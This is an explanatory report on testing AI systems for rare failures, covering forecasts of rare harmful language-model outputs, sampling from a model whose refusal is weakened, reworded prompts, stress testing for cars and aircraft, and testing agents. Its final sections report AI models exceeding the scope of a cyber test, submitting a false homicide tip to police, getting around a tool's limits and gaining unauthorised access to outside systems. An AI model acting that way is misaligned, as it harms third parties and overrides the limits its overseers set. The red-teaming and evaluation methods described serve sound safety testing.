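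Pal and colleagues report a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5 in two very different datasets. The first contains 1,674 wrist-sensor recordings, each a few seconds long and labelled with one of 12 activities. They defined each state as an activity combined with a narrow range of sensor tilt and a narrow range of movement intensity. The second dataset covers 275 hospital admissions, with a state for each four-digit prefix of the main diagnosis code. They conclude that such poor coverage is a general property of machine learning in use.

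Their results on a third dataset, the public PAMAP2 collection, show how much the blind-spot mass depends on the definition of a state. They used 1,533 recordings of two people. Defining one state per activity gave 14 states. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The blind-spot mass rose with each finer division, although the recordings stayed the same.

A state that appears fewer than five times contains at most four recordings, so 14 such states could contain at most 56 of the 1,533 recordings, or 3.7%. The limit is 11.5% for 44 states and 20.4% for 78, so the 95% cannot come from these divisions of PAMAP2. To reach it with the 1,674 wrist recordings, Pal and colleagues must have divided them into roughly 400 states or more. The result depends on how finely the recordings are divided, ranging from zero with a single state for all of them to 100%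 with a separate state for each. The 94.9% found in both datasets is therefore weak evidence for a general law.

The calculation also assigns zero probability to states that never appear in the data. Pal and colleagues present blind-spot mass as a Good-Turing method, but they used observed frequencies for their results, so a state seen three times in 1,674 recordings gets a probability of 3/1,674. At τ = 1, this calculation would return a blind-spot mass of zero for any dataset, however small.

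At τ = 5 the omission matters much less. Under Good-Turing, the total probability of all states seen exactly r times is about (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/n, where fᵣ₊₁ is the number of states seen r + 1 times. Summing this from r = 0 to 4 gives the share of observations whose state appears one to five times. Observed frequencies give the share whose state appears one to four times, so the two results differ only by the observations in states seen exactly five times. In the hospital data, 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that fewer than five admissions shared. The other 14 admissions could include at most two codes with exactly five admissions each. The Good-Turing figure would therefore be between 94.9% and 98.5%, so the choice of estimator did not inflate the 95%.

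A model can perform well even when its blind-spot mass is high. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in use, and only 5% of the probability lies in states with five or more examples. Even if it makes no mistakes in those states, it must be right at least about 89.5% of the time in the rest. Models can often handle a combination of tilt and movement they have rarely seen, because they have seen similar ones. Blind-spot mass is more useful for deciding where to collect data, since testers can list the states that contribute most to it.

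### Forecasting from the ten riskiest queries

Language models answer billions of queries a day, but a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of tests for harmful behaviour. The sets were large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model may comply with a request it has refused before, so even a refused query carries a risk that testers can measure. Their method has four steps:

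1. For each test query, measure the elicitation probability p, which is the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and the share of test queries that score at least as high as each. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

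Suppose that in a test with 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Making the group ten times more selective reduces the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. A straight line in step 3 means that every further factor of ten reduces the remaining exponent by a third. The forecast is therefore 10^−2.67, or about 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 10^−1.78, or about 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000. Developers could expect one query in 100,000 to work about once in 60 attempts, although none in the test worked more than about once in 10,000.

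The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this kind of plot. They use only the ten highest scores because the theory describes only the tail. Using so few scores makes the forecast sensitive to which queries are in the test set.

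The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 queries, which the researchers split into small test sets and much larger sets that represented real use. In most experiments, p was the probability that the model being tested would answer a query with one particular harmful sentence. They could calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, without generating answers.

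When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk of the worst query. Across all test sizes, including sets of only 100 queries, 72% were. The method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

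The remaining forecasts could be very wrong. Across all test sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if the 72% of forecasts within a factor of ten were all off by the full factor, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Most of the true probabilities were tiny, so these errors were small in absolute terms, but a developer who multiplies a forecast by billions of queries needs the right order of magnitude.

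In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues generated many answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a key word from the harmful information. Sometimes no test query had an elicitation probability above 50%, but a query in the larger set did. The method predicted this in 75% of such cases. It also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about, for example, whether a model would resist being shut down. The average error in the worst-case probability was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline. But the baseline did about as well when the researchers combined the answers to ten questions at a time.

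A system can also become risky even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful answer. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, using 1,000 test queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rare-event estimators with a rule that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. With that weighting, an estimator that always overestimates could score better than one that is closer on average but often too low.

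### Measuring rare answers with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly used one fixed sentence because generating enough answers to measure small probabilities takes a lot of computation. But a model can express the same harmful information in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability of any harmful answer to a given query, using another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

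They first showed that many requests can produce a harmful answer, even if only rarely. They gave 313 harmful requests from a public collection to five models with safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

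To avoid generating 10,000 answers per query, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern in its internal activity that leads it to refuse. This version often gives harmful answers, and each one is weighted by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe version. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less probable in the original. The estimate is then 250/5,000/500, or one in 10,000. If testers instead generated 500 answers from the original model, they would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

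The unsafe version must stay fairly close to the original, or a few answers with very large weights can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues therefore mixed the two models, let the original finish some of the answers, and searched for the settings with the lowest expected error. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

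Ordinary sampling could check the estimates only for queries where it had found harmful answers, so the comparison excluded the rest. Even when ten of 10,000 sampled answers are harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for a request to the model Phi-4. If that estimate is right, ordinary sampling would produce an average of one harmful answer in every 200 billion. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimates, and the method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

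An accurate estimate for one query can be far off for a nearly identical query. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt to trick the models. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern. With 100 answers per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of a sample of original requests and to 61% of their worst rewordings.

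The researchers then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so almost every request had versions in both groups. The experiment therefore shows that testers can predict the risk posed by new wordings of requests they have already tested, but it doesn't test requests on new subjects.

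Importance sampling deliberately produces many failures. This is usually acceptable with text in a laboratory, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that it may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The paper instead applies the forecasting method of Jones and colleagues outside language models, and trains agents so that their worst risks are easier to forecast.

### New sources and missing categories

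All these methods can account only for rare events that come from the same source as the test data. If the 2,000 encounters in the fleet's log come from dry streets in Phoenix, the 3% applies to more driving on those streets, not to driving on snow in Oslo. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and simulated-use queries from the same generator, and did not study what happens when the two come from different sources. They hope that past queries will often represent future ones, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new settings.

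Testers can measure the effect of a new source once they have some data from it. If 30 of the first 200 encounters in Oslo are of types missing from the Phoenix log, the old log leaves out about 15% of what the car meets there. A small trial with real users can provide a similar estimate for a language model. The trial is much more useful before full release, and its results become outdated if users later change their behaviour.

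Even within one source, the estimates omit any event that the categories cannot represent. The motorway scenes that Roßberg and colleagues used record only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a car swerving round a mattress looks like a lane change. Their network also assigns every scene to the nearest existing category, so it cannot flag a scene that fits none of them. For language models, the equivalent is a harmful behaviour that nobody told the judge to look for. It has no measured elicitation probability, so a forecast cannot include it.

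Putting everything unfamiliar into one category can make the estimate worse. Suppose that 40 of the 60 types seen once in the fleet's log are unfamiliar objects. If the software records all of them as "other", they become a single type seen 40 times. That leaves only 20 types seen once, so the estimated chance of meeting something new falls from 3% to 1%, even though the fleet has met the same objects.

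## How do testers search for failures that nobody listed?

The fleet's testers can tell from a missing mass of 3% that there are still new kinds of encounter on the road, but not what they are. To find some of them before an accident happens, testers can combine known conditions systematically, use a program to search for failures in a simulator, or look for unusual scenes in recordings from the road. All three methods can find failures that no engineer wrote down as a scenario, but each covers only part of the range of possible situations.

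### Every pair instead of every combination

Twenty factors with five values each give about 95 trillion combinations. They give only 4,750 pairs of values, because there are 190 ways to choose two factors and 25 pairs of values for each choice. One run contains 190 of these pairs, so a covering array that includes every pair needs at least 4,750/190 = 25 runs, and in practice a few dozen are enough.

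Combinatorial testing, which tries settings in combination, works well if most failures depend on only a few factors. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied what triggered failures in software such as web browsers and medical devices. According to The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software*, two interacting variables were enough to trigger 70 to 95% of the failures, and practically none needed more than six. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* gives the example of a failure that occurs only when the altitude adjustment is at zero metres and the flow is below 2.2 litres per minute. Testers would find this failure if they covered all pairs of settings, but would miss it if they tried each setting separately.

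*Combinatorial Testing for Cybersecurity and Reliability* (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial on complex avionics software. A program generated 47,040 test cases in 75 seconds, and running and analysing them took 2.6 hours. The tests found every defect the engineers had planted. Finding planted defects is weaker evidence that the method works than finding natural ones, because the engineers decide how many factors each planted defect involves.

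Pairwise tests can miss failures that need three or more factors. Three factors with five values each have 125 combinations, so 50 runs leave at least 60% of them untested. For four factors, the untested share is at least 92%. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise tests could identify 50 to 97% of the faults, and mentions a medical device with an error that required four particular values at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering larger groups, up to four to six factors. But covering every group of six among the 20 factors takes at least 5^6 = 15,625 runs, which is easy in a fast simulator but impractical on a test track.

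NIST's finding comes from ordinary software, where a failure like the one with the altitude setting often comes from a condition that somebody wrote in the code. A neural network contains no such written condition. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, describes it as an assumption of the method that a few factors cause most failures.

In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) checked directly whether combined changes expose failures that single changes miss. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs, then degraded the photographs in five ways, such as blur, and the wording in five ways, such as typing errors. Each change had four strengths, so pairing a photograph change with a wording change gave 5 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 400 combinations per question. For two of the models, both from the Qwen family, they took the questions that the model still answered correctly when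 each change was applied alone. The models got between 26 and 29% of these questions wrong under at least one combination, although they failed fewer than 0.6% of all the combined tests.

Wan and Wang then asked how many of the affected questions a tester would find with only 25 combined tests per question:

| How the tester chooses the 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
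| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 designs) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models first | 80% | 80% |

The covering arrays did better than chance, but they missed more than two-fifths of the affected questions even though they covered every pair. A tester who had records from older models did much better. The two Qwen models have only about seven and eight billion parameters, so the failure rates may be quite different for the leading models. The experiment still shows that full pairwise coverage is a weak guarantee for at least some AI components.

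### Searching for the likeliest failure

A covering array fixes all its runs in advance. A search program can instead learn from each run where to look next. In *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018), the program controls everything uncertain in a simulator, such as the wind or the movements of other vehicles. At each time step it chooses a disturbance, and the simulator returns the probability of that disturbance, the response of the system under test and whether a failure has occurred. The program's total reward for a run is

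Σ log pₜ + R if the run ends in failure, or Σ log pₜ − d if it does not,

where pₜ is the probability (for continuous disturbances, the probability density) of the disturbance at step t, R is a bonus and d is how far the system stayed from failing. The distance d tells the program when it is getting warmer. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that fail, the likeliest earns the most. If a pedestrian could cause a crash either with one movement that has a probability of 1 in 100 or with three movements of 1 in 10 each, the program should settle on the first, which is ten times as probable.

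Lee and colleagues applied this to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The program searched 100 simulated encounters and found a failure in 18. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds one pilot took to react, so that pilot's aircraft began its climb from below the other. Ordinary simulation would have needed far more runs. In nearly six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision about once in every 5,700.

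The program was steering the aircraft towards failures, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 encounters cannot be counted as safe, because when the search ends without a failure, Lee and colleagues cannot tell whether none was possible or the program missed one.

They also built a version that runs two systems side by side under the same disturbances and looks for cases where only one fails. Developers could use it to compare an AI component before and after retraining.

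Many failures that such a search finds are of little use to engineers. Another car can always swerve into a lane too late for anybody to react, and a program rewarded for every crash will find such cases. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the original method tended to produce unavoidable crashes and repeat the same types. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and got a wider variety of failures. *Dynasto* (2026) trains an adversary car to cause collisions through plausible driving, and *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalises traffic that departs too far from normal. These changes make the results more relevant, but somebody has to define plausible driving, and the search then avoids whatever that definition excludes.

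### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Adaptive stress testing finds failures without measuring how often they would occur. Accelerated sampling aims to do both. Testers run dangerous situations more often than they would normally occur, then correct for the excess with importance sampling, the weighting method that Angell and colleagues used for harmful answers from language models.

Suppose that in one of every 1,000 real situations, a car follows another too closely to avoid a crash if the car ahead brakes suddenly, and that it crashes in a tenth of those situations. The true failure probability is then 1 in 10,000, and 1,000 ordinary simulated runs would probably contain no crash. If testers instead draw half of the 1,000 runs from the close-following situations, they can expect about 50 crashes. These situations are now about 500 times too common, so testers count each crash as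 1/500 of a crash. The 50 crashes then add up to 0.1 of a crash in 1,000 runs, which gives the estimate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs to produce 50 crashes.

Feng, Sun and colleagues made this approach well known with their 2023 *Nature* paper, *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Another technique, subset simulation, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one run in ten brings two cars within 20 metres of each other, and one in ten of those brings them within 10 metres, and so on, then six such steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million.

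The importance-sampling example assumed that testers already knew which situations were dangerous. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the certification company DNV, explains a 2026 DNV method that finds them first. The method fits a statistical model to the first test results to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. It then runs more tests near that boundary, draws extra samples from the region that seems dangerous, and weights the results. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen confidence level, such as 99.9%. In simulations of a car's adaptive cruise control and of a drone keeping its height, the method gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling.

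If the statistical model overlooks a dangerous region, the extra samples will be concentrated elsewhere. DNV's method therefore keeps drawing some runs from the ordinary distribution. In the example above, there would be 500 of these runs, and they would have only about a 5% chance of hitting an overlooked region that occurs in 1 of every 10,000 runs on average. DNV acknowledges that the bound also depends on a realistic simulator and on correct assumptions about how often each condition occurs in use.

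### Coverage inside the network

Statement coverage is a poor measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested, so researchers looked for an equivalent based on its neurons, the small units that each compute one number from their inputs. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output has exceeded some threshold in at least one test. Researchers hoped that neurons no test had activated would point to untested behaviour, as an unused error handler does in ordinary software. Stricter versions count several ranges of output for each neuron, or combinations of active neurons.

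The analogy is weak because an error handler has one job, which a test can check by running it, while a neuron usually contributes a little to many different answers. Seeing a neuron active once does not show that those answers are right. Ten pictures might activate all 1,000 neurons of a small network, yet they would produce at most ten of the 2^1000 possible patterns of neurons being on or off. Testers can also raise the share of neurons activated by using strange images that no camera would produce.

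Wan and Wang cite a later evaluation in which higher neuron coverage did not always mean finding more defects, so they judge their own tests by the failures those tests expose. Neuron coverage may still help a tester notice that a set of images has very little variety, but high coverage is no reason to stop testing.

Coverage of situations is easier to interpret. *WM-Cov* (2026), a proposal for driving simulations, tracks which kinds of interaction, risk, behaviour and failure the simulated drives have produced, separately and in selected pairs. It also records whether each result is valid as test evidence. The coverage percentages again depend on the categories people chose.

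### Results without a known right answer

When a search produces 10,000 new situations, testers must also judge whether the system handled each one correctly. A collision is easy to recognise, but for many outputs nobody has written down the right answer. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing the system's outputs with each other. The tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, or alter it in a known way, and checks whether the new output is as expected.

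*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that some autopilots passed a scenario in simulated traffic but failed it after the researchers rotated the whole scene on the map, leaving every distance and speed unchanged. Another autopilot, LMDrive, had to merge onto a road while an approaching car was 35 metres from the merge point. It correctly went first. When the researchers added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass. Waiting did no harm here, but it shows that LMDrive's decision depended on a car that should have been irrelevant.

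Testers must make sure that the change is harmless. Two people checked 300 of Wan and Wang's altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning. A more serious problem is that a system can pass the test by being consistently wrong. A detector that never recognises people in wheelchairs will miss them in both the original scene and the rotated one, so it passes.

Differential testing gives the same input to the system and to a different one. If their outputs disagree, at least one is wrong. Testers don't need to know the right answer here either, but two systems trained on similar data can make the same mistake, as the 50 medical models did.

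Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, use the comparison more narrowly, to find out whether a task that an agent failed was possible at all. Their tool, AIProbe, divides the range of every setting into equal intervals and samples from each, so that the tests spread across the whole range. A separate planner then searches for any sequence of actions that completes each task. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the agent is at fault, and if no such sequence exists, the task was impossible.

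In one experiment, the agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Of 10,000 generated tasks, about 6,815 were impossible, for instance because lava blocked every route. The agent solved all the others. A tester who only counted failures would have recorded a 68% failure rate for an agent that had made no mistakes. When the researchers removed the lava from the agent's model of the world, the agent failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 possible tasks, and AIProbe attributed these failures to the agent.

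The 68% figure reflects the task generator more than the world, because the generator could fill anything from none to all of the grid with lava. The lava agent, which planned its route with a model of the grid, was also much simpler than a learned driving system. On harder problems, the planner itself becomes the bottleneck. It ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks in a game where a bird flies between pipes. It could not handle a walking robot at all, because the same actions did not always produce the same result.

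Even correct verdicts can be hard to interpret. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, Mehta and colleagues damaged the agent, for example by hiding its distance from the other aircraft. The damaged versions made fewer than half as many errors as the original. They flew faster and so escaped some collisions. A developer choosing the version with the fewest errors would therefore have picked a defective one.

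### Random roads or constructed dangers?

Developers of self-driving cars often report how far their cars have driven and how rarely something went wrong. Many researchers prefer to construct critical scenarios, which are short situations designed to be difficult. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* finds serious flaws in both methods.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* argues against testing by random driving because a careless car can pass most of the time. Suppose a car never adjusts its speed when it merges onto a main road, where another car is approaching the merge point at the same speed. They collide only if their distances from that point differ by ten metres or less. If the difference is equally likely to be anything up to 100 metres, the careless car gets through 90% of its merges, and each one adds to its record of safe miles. Random routes also include too few unusual places.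 The ten built-in maps of Carla, a popular driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts in total. The paper therefore recommends counting how many conflicts a car met and how each one ended, instead of counting miles.

Constructed scenarios have the opposite problem, because they often make the tested car fail through no fault of its own. People who re-examined 192 crashes from the scenario generator AV-Fuzzer attributed 151 to the other vehicles. Another method placed cars at random and kept them at constant speed, and the other vehicles caused all 1,109 of its crashes. Generators also produce near-duplicates. DoppelTest produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct, and the rest differed in details unrelated to the tested car's decisions.

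The paper proposes calculating the hardest scenario a car can still handle. At a junction, the tested car must give way to a car approaching at the speed limit, while a stationary vehicle blocks the road beyond. If the tested car needs three seconds to reach the conflict point and the speed limit is 15 metres per second, it can go first only if the other car is at least 45 metres away. It must also be able to stop before it reaches the stationary vehicle. Testers then concentrate on distances near these limits. The tested car should wait if the other car is 40 metres away, but waiting when the other car is 80 metres away is too cautious.

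This makes the tests fair to the car, but the method assumes that everybody else obeys the traffic rules. A test programme restricted to lawful behaviour would have left out the woman in Tempe, as Uber's software largely did. Developers also want to know whether the car could have avoided a crash that was legally someone else's fault. AIProbe checks whether any action would have succeeded, which is the better filter for critical error testing.

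A second objection applies to every kind of critical scenario. Testers who concentrate on hard cases assume that a car that passes them will also pass easier ones. The researchers checked this on eight open autopilots in simulation. Five failed an easier case after passing a harder one, including all four that use a single AI system to turn camera images and other sensor data into driving decisions. Where such failures occurred, they made up 1.7 to 7.3% of the cases for that type of manoeuvre. Wan and Wang's results show the same pattern in a very different task. Of the questions that the Qwen models answered correctly under all 25 of the strongest combinations, they got 11 to 14% wrong under a milder one.

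An autopilot that completed a whole run safely could still crash when started from the middle of it. Carla's own autopilot started towards a junction at 5 metres per second, accelerated and crossed safely in front of another car. The researchers then began a new run from a point it had passed through, with its speed and the other car's position the same as before. This time it accelerated less and crashed. All eight autopilots were inconsistent in this way when accelerating, and seven were when braking.

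A tester who counts only collisions can also miss a car that avoids them by failing to complete a manoeuvre. At least three of the autopilots never completed a lane change, however much room they had.

The paper concludes that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design autopilots to be consistent. It expresses doubt that anyone can ensure this for the all-in-one AI systems. The failure rates come from open autopilots in simulators, so they are weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, but the same logic applies to them. A pass on a hard case does not show that a system will pass the easy ones until testers have checked that it is consistent.

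Testers can estimate an accident rate from random driving, which includes unmodelled events, but constructed scenarios find failures in far fewer runs. Importance sampling lets testers estimate an accident rate from constructed scenarios too, if they know how common each situation is on the road. Often they don't, so a developer needs both kinds of test.

### What a simulator leaves out

Adaptive stress testing, accelerated sampling and AIProbe all depend on a simulator, which contains only what somebody modelled. In the ACAS X experiments, the sensors had no noise and every pilot followed the system's advice exactly after a fixed delay. The program could not have found a collision caused by a false distance reading or by a pilot who ignored the advice, however long it searched. Lee and colleagues could add these failures to the simulator only because they are easy to think of.

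These searches therefore mostly find unexpected combinations of things that testers had already thought of. Many failures fit this description. The Cruise dragging, for example, resulted from two errors, a misjudged impact and a mislabelled lane, and a search program that could produce both might well have combined them. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) extends the range of combinations by letting several automated cars drive at once, to find collisions that tests of a single car miss.

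A search could have found the Tempe crash only if the simulator's programmer had allowed simulated pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks.

### Mining recordings for unexplained errors

Recordings from real roads can contain things that nobody modelled. The difficulty is finding them among thousands of ordinary scenes. ISO 21448 calls a condition that brings out a weakness in a system without a fault a triggering condition, and its list of these is deliberately open-ended. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, developed a method for extending it:

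1. Experts draw a diagram of the conditions they expect to cause errors, such as an object being partly hidden or a reflective surface.
2. A program uses one part of the recordings to calculate how often an error occurs under each combination of these conditions.
3. It searches the rest for scenes that contain too many results the diagram makes improbable.
4. Experts look at those scenes and suggest what the diagram is missing.
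5. They add the suggested condition and check whether fewer scenes remain unexplained.

Adee and colleagues tried this on lidar recordings, mostly from European motorways, in which a neural network had to detect vehicles. On average, the program passed only 3.7% of the test scenes to the experts. In one round it selected 62 scenes because of missed vehicles, and the experts could suggest a new condition in 33 of them. They named dense traffic and vehicle size most often, 20 times each. They also noticed cars carried on a trailer, which a scenario list can easily omit.

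Adding traffic density to the diagram reduced the number of unexplained scenes by about 25% for missed vehicles and about 50% for hidden ones. Adding whether the vehicle was parked or moving increased the number by 29%, so the experts rejected that suggestion. Checking suggestions this way is valuable because people readily see patterns in a few dozen odd scenes.

Nobody had labelled which vehicles were on trailers, though, so the researchers could not test that suggestion without going back to the recordings. They also could not determine whether city driving causes more errors, since only 863 of about 200,500 data points came from towns. They acknowledge that even after several rounds, they could not show that the diagram was complete.

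Some errors never reach the experts. The program counts a vehicle as missed only if the reference labels contain it, so it records no error when both the network and the labels omit a vehicle. It also cannot find an error until the fleet has encountered the condition at least once, which may be too late if that first encounter causes an accident.

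## How does testing change when the AI component is a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions. The model reads a request, uses a tool such as a web browser, a database or an email account, and picks its next action based on the result. It repeats this until it judges that the task is done. For example, an agent asked to remove duplicate entries from a company's customer database makes a critical error if it deletes records that nobody can restore.

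Testers could describe a run of the braking car with four factors, but a language-model agent's input is text, which users can phrase in countless ways. The input also includes whatever the agent reads during the run, such as a customer's note in the database. If the agent uses one of ten tools at each of 20 steps, there are 10^20 possible sequences of tools, before counting the different inputs it could give each tool.

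An agent can also reach a correct result by an incorrect route, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*, a testing strategy for companies that build on language models. The duplicates might be gone because the agent restored last month's backup, which had none, and so erased four weeks of orders. A test that only counted duplicates would pass the agent. Badagi and colleagues therefore want testers to check the agent's whole sequence of actions.

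The same request can lead to different actions on different runs, partly because models generate text with some randomness and partly because inboxes and websites change. Badagi and colleagues warn that a cloud provider can update a model without telling its customers, so an agent that passed last week's tests may behave differently today even if the company using it has changed nothing.

### How often to repeat a test

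Suppose the database agent avoids a critical error in 99% of runs. A tester who runs it once will almost certainly see it succeed. If the company then runs it 100 times, the chance of no critical error is 0.99^100, about 37%. To raise that chance to 99%, the agent must make a critical error no more than about once in 10,000 runs. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a critical error to show that.

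A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, shows how much a single run can miss. AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. A single run would have had about a 79% chance of missing this behaviour.

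The table gives the chance of seeing at least one error for an agent this unreliable and for two more reliable agents.

| Number of runs | Errors in 21% of runs | Errors in 1% of runs | Errors in 0.1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

Even 43 runs give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for nine errors in 43 is about 11 to 35%.

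Testers must also decide whether to repeat one task many times or try many tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 99% of runs, but one fails 1% of the time on every task and the other always fails on one task in 100. If testers pick one task and run it 300 times, they have a 95% chance of seeing the first agent fail but only a 1% chance of seeing the second fail. If they run 100 tasks three times each, they are just as likely to see the first agent fail, and they are certain to see the second fail if its bad task is among the 100. Spreading runs across tasks is therefore the better way to find errors. Repeating a task is useful once testers have found an error and want to know how often it occurs. Forecasts from the riskiest queries, like those of Jones and colleagues, can reduce the number of runs, but only for behaviour that somebody has decided to measure.

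### When a test affects real people

An agent with an internet connection can affect strangers during a test, whereas a failed car test with a dummy on a closed track hurts nobody. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models: running commands on an outside server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, reaching data that the site's owner had restricted, and getting around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

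In one evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, which had a form for tips from the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page gave no description. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

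Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police in the second week of October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Everybody present at a test track notices a collision, but a false tip looks like any other completed form until somebody reads the transcript.

The evaluation's designers had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they had not forbidden it to submit forms. They had assumed that a test on live websites would not affect anyone outside it as long as the model followed its instructions. A list of forbidden actions can be incomplete, like a list of scenarios, and this one was the test's only safeguard. Testers have to prevent such a submission whether or not the model intends to mislead anyone. Anthropic thinks that the model was only producing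 example content and had no such intent, though it says that further analysis may change this view.

The separation between test and world can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts with internet access, and Anthropic found the fourth case among these while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then filtered about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected. This review found the same four cases and no others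 as severe.

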